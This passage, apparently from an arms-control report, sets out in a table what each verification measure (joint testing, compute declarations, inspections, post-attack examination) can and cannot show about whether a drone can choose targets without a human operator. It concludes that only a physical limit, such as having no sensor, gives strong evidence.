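| Notification or hotline | The government has formally repeated its claim | Whether the claim is true |
| Joint testing | One drone waited for an operator in the agreed tests | Whether other settings let it attack alone |
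| Declaration of compute | Almost nothing, since small recognition programs need few chips | Nearly everything about the drone |
| Inspection before use | The processor, wiring and software on that day | What the army installed later |
| Examination after an attack | Whether a person controlled that attack | What the same model of drone did elsewhere |

As with the V2U, a missing radio receiver or a powerful AI chip would make the claim that the drone can't choose its own targets less believable, but The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* warns that neither is conclusive. The best evidence for the claim would be a physical limit, such as having no camera or other sensor that could detect a target.

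If a drone has a camera, a capable processor and software that its owner can replace, inspectors couldn't confirm that it is unable to choose a target without an operator. They could at most report that the software running on the drone when they examined it required an operator to choose the target.
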